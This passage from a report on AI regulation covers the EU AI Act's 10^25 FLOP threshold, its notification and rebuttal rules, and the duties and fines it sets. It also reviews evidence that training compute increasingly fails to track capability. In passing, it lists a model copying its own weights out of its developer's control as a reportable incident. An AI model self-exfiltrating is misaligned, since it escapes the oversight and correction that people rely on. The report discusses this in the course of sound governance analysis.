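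Neither that document nor the Act's recital on classification compares 10^25 with 10^26. The most likely explanation for the EU's lower threshold is that it wanted to regulate the best models already on the market, while the American order targeted the next generation. The Commerce Department had said that 10^26 exceeded the training compute of "all or virtually all" models in use, so the same figure would have left the EU's upper tier nearly empty. At 10^25, the tier probably included GPT-4, which Belfield estimated at 2 × 10^25.

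Hacker thought even 10^25 was too high because it covered only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models. A threshold of 10^24 would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which Hacker believed already posed systemic risks. Hacker wanted the Commission to lower the threshold after the law passed.

The underlying disagreement was about the purpose of the upper tier. A threshold that covers two or three models may be enough if the aim is to watch for new dangers at the frontier, but a tier meant to cover every model that could cause widespread harm should include older and smaller models too.

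### What the definitions cover

*Article 3*(63), in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products, however the developer releases it. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

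A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the Act's articles) suggests that a model is general enough to count as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add 10^23 training operations as a rough indicator for models that generate language, images or video.

These rules leave out some specialised models that the revoked American order would have covered. Under that order, a developer could have had to report a model trained only on protein sequences if training used more than 10^23 operations. In the EU, the same model would probably not count as a general-purpose model, however much compute its developer used, because it can do only a narrow range of tasks.

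Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard is relative to other models, so a model can meet it whether or not testers have found anything dangerous. It may also stop meeting the standard if later models are much more capable, even though its own abilities haven't changed.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of autonomous models.

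*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* criticises these definitions as tautological. It also questions the meaning of "specific to", since smaller models had already shown most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4. On a strict reading, disinformation might not count as a systemic risk because weaker models can write it too, even if a stronger model makes it much worse.

The vagueness affects which models enter the upper tier less than it affects what their developers must assess. A model qualifies based on its capabilities, and the Commission doesn't have to prove a particular risk first.

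### How compute serves as evidence

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, a model enters the upper tier if suitable technical tools and methods, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Act's next paragraph presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is therefore evidence that the model meets the capability test rather than part of the definition. Recital 111 likewise describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

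The AI Act lets the developer of a weak model above 10^25 operations argue that the presumption of systemic risk is wrong. A strong model below 10^25 can still meet the Act's legal test for systemic risk. The interim test in Biden's revoked order required developers to report any model that passed 10^26 operations, even a weak one.

In practice, 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute works almost like a fixed boundary for developers deciding whether to report a model. Read literally, the Act requires them to notify the European Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. But the Commission says in its answers to common questions that it doesn't expect providers of models below 10^25 to notify it or follow the upper-tier safety rules unless it has designated their model. The Commission must therefore find capable models below that level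 itself.

This makes the law easier to follow, because developers don't have to keep comparing their models with competitors' best models. But a developer with an unusually efficient training method may have no reason to notify the Commission. The Commission's answers are only guidance, and a court could read the Act more strictly.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Springflod's *Annex XIII* (2024), a consultancy's copy of the official text, lists the criteria that the Commission must consider:

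- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related measures such as cost, time and energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability, including autonomy and access to tools
- the model's reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

The annex doesn't weight the criteria or require a model to meet a minimum number of them. Its one specific figure is for business users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. That presumption doesn't automatically put the model in the upper tier, but it gives the Commission a strong reason to consider designating it.

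A company that hosts its model knows how many business accounts it has, but the developer of a model whose weights anyone can download may not know how many companies use it. For downloadable models, the Commission would probably have to rely less on the number of registered users and more on the other criteria.

The criteria let the Commission respond to risks that training compute doesn't measure. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations might become dangerous once it can operate other software, or so widely used that a single fault affects thousands of companies. But developers can't easily predict when the Commission will decide that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

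### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission without delay if its model meets the capability condition, including through the compute presumption. The provider must do so within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will.

The duty to give notice can arise long before training ends. *Recital 112* of the AI Act explains that developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can tell whether a model will pass the threshold. For example, before the main training run for Llama 3.1 405B began, Meta's plan implied about 4 × 10^25 operations. Under the current rules, a developer that adopted such a plan for a model it meant to sell in the EU would have to give notice within two weeks, even if it hadn't begun training.

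A project planned below the threshold can become notifiable later. If a provider plans a run of 9 × 10^24 operations and then decides to extend it to 1.2 × 10^25, the two-week notification period would start when the provider knows that the longer run will go ahead. The Act doesn't specify how certain the provider must be, which leaves some room for delay while plans are changing.

The Act generally excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission nevertheless considers that some duties, including notification, apply during development if the provider intends to release the model in the EU. A provider can also place a model on the market by building it into its own product. Some purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk.

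With its notice, the provider can submit arguments that its model "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider has the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that aren't sufficiently substantiated. The upper-tier duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end at that point. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

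A provider could argue that its model isn't very capable despite the compute used, perhaps because the training went badly, or that the model is highly capable but doesn't present systemic risks. Article 52 describes only the argument about risk. The Commission's answers also allow a provider to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, which makes sense if compute is only evidence of capability.

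The Commission generally won't accept safety measures as a reason to remove a model from the upper tier. For example, a provider can't get its model removed by training it to refuse requests for help with weapons, because the model still has the ability to help and someone might get around the refusal. The revoked American order took the same approach in its definition of dual-use models. If safety measures counted, developers could use untested safeguards to avoid the duty to test them.

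*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares the rebuttal procedure to the EU's Digital Markets Act, under which large technology companies can contest their designation as "gatekeepers". A platform designated under the Digital Services Act has to go to court to contest its designation. The paper suggests that lawmakers allowed a rebuttal for AI models because they knew little about the risks specific to the most capable ones.

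A provider whose model the Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

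### Changing the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change certain details of a law without repeating the full legislative process. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, introduce further thresholds, or update the Annex XIII criteria.

The Act cites algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of reasons to change the threshold, but these can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because capable models can then be trained with less compute and fall below it. If computation gets cheaper, however, the threshold may need to rise to keep the upper tier from filling with models that are no longer near the frontier.

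Recital 111 says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. The Commission can judge a new threshold by that standard, but the recital doesn't specify how many models the upper tier should contain. The phrase "when necessary" leaves the timing of any change largely to the Commission. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still had the original threshold.

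### Duties for each tier

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, lists the basic duties. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content.

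An open-source model is exempt from the documentation duties if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and its provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission adds that the provider must not charge for the model. Providers must still produce the copyright policy and training summary, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what data went into it.

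The open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations and is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk, so its provider can't use the exemption unless it rebuts that presumption. Qwen3-8B, at 1.7 × 10^24, could qualify if its licence meets the conditions and the Commission hasn't designated it. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they placed on the EU market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

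| Duty | General-purpose model | Qualifying open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
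| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Negotiators also disagreed about open release. The Spanish presidency had proposed abolishing the exemption. Hacker wanted minimum standards for open models from 10^24 operations and a ban on open release for high-performing models at around 10^23, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. The Commission now uses 10^23 as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, so such a ban could have affected most open general-purpose models. The Commission notes that open release can help both safety researchers and people who want to remove safeguards.

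The final text deals with this problem by applying the full safety duties to open models in the upper tier. Some of those duties are hard to carry out after release, since a provider can't recall weights that others have copied. The Commission therefore says that providers may need to assess and reduce the risks before publishing the weights.

Article 55 of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the extra duties for all models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate their models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming, which the Act calls adversarial testing. This goes further than the interim clause in Biden's revoked order, which didn't require companies to run any tests. But Article 55 doesn't require outside testers, which Hacker considered a weakness.

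Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, release or use, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from security threats. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable, so providers rely on the voluntary Code of Practice or must show compliance another way.

If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. For AI systems, Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to:

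- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Commission applies the same list to general-purpose models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. Without that addition, a provider could argue that stolen weights weren't reportable until someone had used them to cause harm.

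The Act requires providers to notify the Commission when a model meets the upper-tier condition and to report serious incidents. The Act itself doesn't require them to send the Commission every test result, but the AI Office can request the technical documentation, including evaluation results. Information obtained this way is confidential, so the public may learn little beyond the training summary and the Commission's list of models.

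### Fines

Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

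The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading information, ignoring a request for documents, refusing access for an evaluation, or failing to take measures the Commission has requested. It must first share its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The power to impose these fines began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

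## 2024 to 2026: the evidence on whether training compute tracks capability and risk

The EU AI Act and President Biden's now-revoked executive order both used training compute to identify models for closer official scrutiny. Researchers debated that choice in 2024, before the Act's duties for those models applied, but they had little of the data available now. Compute still separates the largest models from small ones of the same age, but a fixed number of operations becomes a less reliable indicator of capability and risk each year.

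### The exchange of 2024

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker asks whether bigger is always better in computing, and whether a model's risks change once its training compute passes a particular level. *Beyond Training* summarises her as arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is neither stable nor steadily rising, and that thresholds ignore what people do with a model after training.

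Hooker headed Cohere For AI, part of the AI company Cohere, which published a policy primer based on the essay. The primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, warned that thresholds could also divert safety staff from harms that are already happening. Cohere develops language models, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome, but outsiders can check many of the technical claims against public data.

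Heim and Koessler replied that the essay raised some real problems but misrepresented existing laws and misunderstood what a threshold is for. They proposed using training compute only to decide which models get a closer look. They argued that rules on copyright, privacy and discrimination shouldn't depend on compute, because small models raise those problems too. Both sides considered compute a very crude proxy for risk, and the reply cited the essay on this point, but they disagreed about how much the crudeness matters.

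How much it matters if a compute threshold covers the wrong companies depends on the duty it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if developers only have to register their models, a company covered by mistake loses little beyond the time spent on extra paperwork. A rule that stops a company from releasing a model requires weighing costs and benefits much more carefully. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology companies, in force since January 2025, similarly sets higher thresholds for stricter duties. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs* that investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 operations, while the rule prohibits certain deals above 10^25, or above 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequences.

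The paperwork argument doesn't address the other possible mistake, which is missing a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold. The developer of such a model files no report, so the government isn't told about it.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, also worry that thresholds will change how developers build models. A company might choose a design because it uses fewer operations, or stop training just below the threshold and release a model that makes more mistakes than it should. Developers already have commercial reasons to save compute, so the first effect would be hard to detect. The second seems unlikely where the duty is only to report. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 proposal to take each company a few hundred hours a year, which would cost very little compared with a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars. Stopping early would be more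 plausible if the duties were much heavier.

Pistillo and colleagues, who also supported the filter, pointed out that compute could matter in court even without a threshold. A person suing a developer for negligence usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a judge might treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have expected the model to have dangerous abilities. Government agencies could also use compute as evidence of such abilities when they assess threats to national security.

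### What compute still predicts

Epoch AI tested the link between training compute and ability fairly directly. Using models whose compute was known, it fitted a curve relating compute to scores on each of several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). It then estimated the compute of models left out of the fitting, using only their scores. These estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0.

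An error of that size is small when the models being compared differ in compute by a factor of a thousand. Near a legal threshold it matters a great deal:

| Model | True training compute in FLOP | Compute estimated from test scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

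Qwen2.5 72B used less compute than the EU threshold but scored like a model above it. The test also somewhat overstates how well compute tracks capability, because Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family and didn't apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The result supports using compute to compare models of the same kind and period, but a legal threshold has to work over a longer period.

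### How far a fixed threshold slips in three years

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it.

To measure it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to put old and new models on one scale. Most benchmarks are too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. The team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 overlapping benchmarks, and gave every model a single number for ability. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. They then assumed a simple relationship:

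ability = k × ln(F) + b

F is the training compute in FLOP, ln is the natural logarithm, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b represents the quality of a developer's methods and data. A comparison of models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an estimated k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

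By the same figures, ability rises by about 0.3 points a year at constant compute, so models can become more capable without crossing a fixed threshold. After three years, a developer using no more compute than GPT-4 needed could expect a score of about 2.5, similar to that of OpenAI's much stronger reasoning model o3. Multiplying compute by ten adds about 0.39 points, equivalent to roughly 16 months of progress at constant compute. A developer at the EU threshold of 10^25 can therefore match what a developer at the American threshold of 10^26 achieved about 16 months earlier.

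These results are shaky because k came from only three families of Meta models, with four models in each. Llama 2 gave a 4-fold annual improvement and Llama 3.1 gave a 20-fold one, within a full range of 1 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year.

Epoch AI's newest estimate, published in February 2026, is higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. His guess includes improvements from training after pre-training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a still higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least compute so far and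 combines the trends using weights its author chose by judgement.

Small differences in the annual rate become enormous after three years:

| Annual fall in compute needed | Estimate | Fall after three years | Compute then needed for an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end for Epoch AI | 8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | Central estimate by Ho and colleagues | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^23 |
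| 10 times | Best guess by Epoch AI | 1,000 times | 10^23 |
| 50 times | High end for Epoch AI | 125,000 times | 8 × 10^20 |
| 60 times | MIRI | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Biden's executive order set the US reporting threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. Three years later, Epoch AI's best guess is that a capability that took 10^26 operations to train then would take 10^23 now, an amount of compute a university laboratory could afford.

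The lower rows of the table are hard to take literally. Trends drawn through a few models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Treated as a trend, that pair implies an efficiency gain of more than 200 million times a year. Ho also doubts that rates like 10 times a year can compound for long. That rate implies a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used the same training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on a general knowledge test. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI estimates a more modest gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

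Algorithmic progress may also help people training small models less than it helps the leading developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, and from a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. In the paper's experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. If most progress works like that, models below a fixed threshold gain dangerous abilities more slowly than the table suggests. But the largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating the trend to 10^23. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training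 compute, which better data explains more easily than scale.

Even the lowest rate in the table, 2 times a year, is a problem for a law meant to last. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would now take about an eighth of that, which is well below the American threshold and only just above the European one. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

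### DeepSeek-V3, a strong model below both thresholds

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the US one. A dense model with the same number of parameters would have needed about 6 × 10^25 operations to train on the same text, six times the EU threshold.

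DeepSeek then trained V3 further to make R1, a reasoning model that, in Epoch AI's words, seemed to "catch up to OpenAI's o1 within months". OpenAI hasn't disclosed o1's training compute, but Epoch AI thinks it was probably above 10^25 operations. R1's extra training also counts towards the EU total, but DeepSeek would have had to use another 6.7 × 10^24 operations for that training, twice as many as for V3, to reach the EU threshold.

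Inflection-2 is an example of the opposite mistake. The start-up Inflection announced the model in 2023 and reported training it with about 10^25 operations, which is the EU threshold. When Epoch AI searched for other models above 10^25, it cited Inflection-2 as one example of a weaker model at that scale. A rule based only on compute would therefore come closer to covering Inflection-2 than R1.

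As with GPT-4, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5 exceeds the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Ho and colleagues ranked GPT-5 among the most capable models of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, and if GPT-5 used a fifth of that, it was roughly at the threshold. But Epoch AI's older list gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would put GPT-5 below the threshold.

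Supporters of thresholds have a reasonable answer to cases like R1. The first model to reach a new level of ability has usually been expensive, so a threshold near the frontier gives the government early notice of what cheaper models will later be able to do. The notice may be short, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. A year's warning can still make a reporting rule useful, but a rule meant to keep an ability from people who would misuse it would fail after that year unless the government used the time to prepare defences.

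### Ability gained after the main training run

A reasoning model can spend far more inference compute on a hard question than an ordinary chatbot does. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a developer could use this extra compute to make a model below a training threshold as capable as models above it. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (September 2026), an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length.

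The size of that example is hypothetical, but Epoch AI reports a measured gain. On science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with 10 times more training compute. A gain of that size would let a reasoning model at the EU threshold match an ordinary model at the US threshold, at least on those tests, which suit long reasoning particularly well.

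Performance levels off as inference compute grows, until researchers find ways to use more. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reports that performance on one set of puzzles kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but argues that a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount. Inference also costs money for every question, whereas a developer pays for training once. That may not deter someone who needs a dangerous answer only a few times.

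Adding inference to the legal count would be awkward because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model, and the same model could cross the threshold within a day. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one for other systems. The lower threshold would need a further condition, such as training for long reasoning, or it would replace the higher one.

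The EU counts compute used for reinforcement learning, so moving compute there from pre-training doesn't by itself take a model out of the upper tier. But nobody has shown that an operation used for reinforcement learning adds the same amount of capability as one used for pre-training. GPT-5 suggests that it can add more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the result outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, including PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on this further training to measure how quickly it is becoming more efficient.

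Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a third factor that weakens the link between training compute and capability. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability and used 3 percent of its training compute. Estimates of a distilled model's training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. The AI Act's recital counts synthetic data generation, but generating text takes far less compute than training the model that generates it. The forward passes needed to generate a trillion tokens with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 2 percent of the compute Meta used to train that model.

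Distillation requires an existing stronger model, so it mainly helps developers who are catching up. This fits the early-warning argument because the stronger model may well be above the threshold, but that doesn't help a regulator who needs to know about the models distilled from it.

*Beyond Training* lists reusing parts of older models and enlarging an existing model as other ways to stay below a threshold. It proposes separate controls on running models, applied through the cloud companies that host them. By its assessment, 15 of its 20 mechanisms rely on technology already in commercial use. But none would be adequate against a capable state running its own model. Checking individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than checking training runs does.

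### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and it couldn't rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI separately identifies Grok 4 as the largest training run it knows of.

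The list's newest models date from mid-2025, so all these counts are too low for December 2026. The counts were uncertain even for mid-2025, because Epoch AI rates only 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It included ten models mainly by judging their performance, their relation to other models or their developers' resources.

The models come from only 12 developers, and 19 of the models are from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The regulator's job therefore looks more manageable when counted by company instead of by model, though each new model still needs its own evaluation.

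Two forecasts from 2025 predict rapid growth. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Its range for the lower threshold is 103 to 306. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only notable models, such as those that are widely used or set new records:

| Date | Threshold | Forecast number of models |
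|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 10^26 | About 10 |
| Start of 2027 | 10^26 | About 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) |
| End of 2028 | 10^25 | 165 (range 103 to 306) |
| End of 2028 | 10^26 | 81 |
| By 2030 | 10^26 | 235 (61 to 528 across scenarios) |

The 33 models known to exceed the EU threshold appeared in a little over two years after GPT-4, or about 15 a year. To reach 165 by the end of 2028, developers would have to release about 38 a year from mid-2025. That is possible if the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, as they have since 2020, because a run at the EU threshold already uses only one-fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The forecast for 10^26 is harder to judge because developers increasingly disclose less about their training. Only three models are known to have passed that level, far fewer than the 10 expected by the start of 2026, so the forecast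 may be too high or the public count too low.

A fixed threshold therefore becomes too high for some models and too low for others, which is one reason the EU's debate over its threshold has been so difficult.

Regulators could instead define the threshold as a share of the largest training run, which would keep the number of covered models small. In a typical year, only about three notable models have used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 such models in 2030. But as with the AI Act's relative standard for high-impact capabilities, a model could drop out of coverage while remaining as dangerous as before.

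### Capability tests as legal triggers

Even if compute is only a proxy for capability, Heim and Koessler reject direct capability tests as the first filter because the tests come too late. Developers could test early versions of a model during training, but someone must first decide which companies have to do that.

A test's result also depends on how hard the testers try. Ho and colleagues point out that scores often change with the wording of the question, the software tools connected to the model and the amount of inference compute. A model that fails when asked once to break into a server might succeed if given a terminal, a memory and a hundred attempts. Heim and Koessler want testers to use fine-tuning and other enhancements to bring out everything a model can do. A legal threshold based on tests would have to specify how much effort testers must make, or a developer could stay below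 the threshold by testing badly.

Developers also have an incentive to understate their models' capabilities, since a low score on a hacking test would spare them legal duties. Independent testers would reduce the problem, but they would need access to the model before its release.

Most benchmarks also stop being useful within months or a few years, once the best models all get nearly full marks. A threshold of 80 percent on a test could at first single out one model and later cover nearly every new one. Very hard tests have the opposite problem, because models of quite different ability all score close to zero on them. A regulator would have to replace the test regularly and show that the new threshold was as demanding as the old one. Ho and colleagues' combined scale is a possible way to do this, but errors in the underlying benchmarks carry over to it.

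A single score also hides differences between skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its overall index, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Fable led Astra by 167 to 164. The AI Act refers to "the most advanced" models, and applying such a test requires deciding which skill counts. A general index is probably too broad for a threshold aimed at weapons or hacking, since a model could be average overall and very good at the one task that matters.

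These weaknesses are less serious when tests follow a compute threshold, as in Heim and Koessler's scheme, because by then a model exists and officials know whom to ask about it.

### The Carnegie proposal to measure the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes applying the rules to the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, regardless of which of their models pass a threshold. It suggests first identifying these companies by their annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an example.

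Supporters of a spending test argue that many risks depend on how a company operates. Weak security puts all its models at risk of theft, and its staff may use a powerful model internally for months before any release. A rule that starts with one finished model can miss both. Reinforcement learning, distillation and better data also weaken the link between training compute and capability, but a company still has to pay for them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. A spending test would include that money, hardly any of which is reflected in a count of computing operations.

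The main objection is that a small company could build a dangerous model. At Heim and Koessler's chip prices, training DeepSeek-V3 would have cost a few million dollars, excluding staff, failed experiments and everything DeepSeek had built before. Supporters can answer that such developers have mostly trailed the frontier, so the largest spenders would already have reported the same abilities. Supporters of compute thresholds make the same early-warning argument, but in both cases the earlier reports would give the government no information about the small company itself.

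A spending test would also cover rich companies with harmless models, such as a carmaker that spends heavily on driver assistance. Lawmakers could fix this by limiting the test to companies that develop general-purpose models, but they would then need to define such models, and the test would lose much of its simplicity.

A company could also understate its research spending by moving the research into a subsidiary or joint venture, or by classifying it as ordinary product development. Adding up spending across the whole corporate group would prevent the simplest evasions, and tax authorities have long experience with similar ones. Still, the number of operations a chip performs does not depend on how the work is classified. Spending by foreign developers would be especially hard to check, since many publish no detailed accounts.

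A fixed spending threshold would need updating too. If AI spending keeps growing, more companies will pass $1 billion each year, just as more models pass 10^26 operations. The threshold could also become too high, because falling computing costs allow a company to build a more capable model on the same budget. A regulator can tell from a developer's size whether it can afford to comply and whether it is probably near the frontier. Size is also less likely than training compute to become an outdated measure because of a new training method.

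### The combinations that researchers favour

None of the main participants in this debate wants to use a single fixed number to decide which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler would add capability tests. They would also combine compute with the number of users, which is known only after release, to identify models that matter because so many people rely on them. Cohere asks for thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations, and other ways of choosing which models to examine. *Beyond Training* proposes adding controls on inference.

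Some researchers have considered using "effective compute", which multiplies a model's training compute by the efficiency of the methods behind it, relative to a chosen base year. A model trained with 10^25 operations, using methods ten times as efficient as those of the base year, has an effective compute of 10^26. This measure could in principle keep a threshold from becoming outdated as methods improve, but the regulator would have to choose the multiplier. Expert estimates of the annual improvement range from 2 to 50 times, and developers keep their best methods secret, so every borderline case could be disputed.

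How a law combines its tests matters as much as which tests it uses. A law that requires a developer to meet both a compute threshold and a size test, as the enacted state laws do for their heavier duties, exempts more small firms but covers fewer models than either test would alone. To miss fewer models, a law has to apply when either test is met or let officials add models by name. DeepSeek-V3 was far below both compute thresholds, and its developer may well have spent less than $1 billion a year. The Commission could designate a model like that under its power to add models below 10^25, but only after someone had noticed how capable it was.

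## 2024 to 2026: state laws in California, New York and Illinois

While researchers argued about which test to use, California, New York and Illinois combined two. Their laws use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations to identify frontier models and a revenue test to decide which developers have heavier duties. The laws mostly require developers to explain publicly how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state. All three are milder than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

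### SB 1047 and the veto

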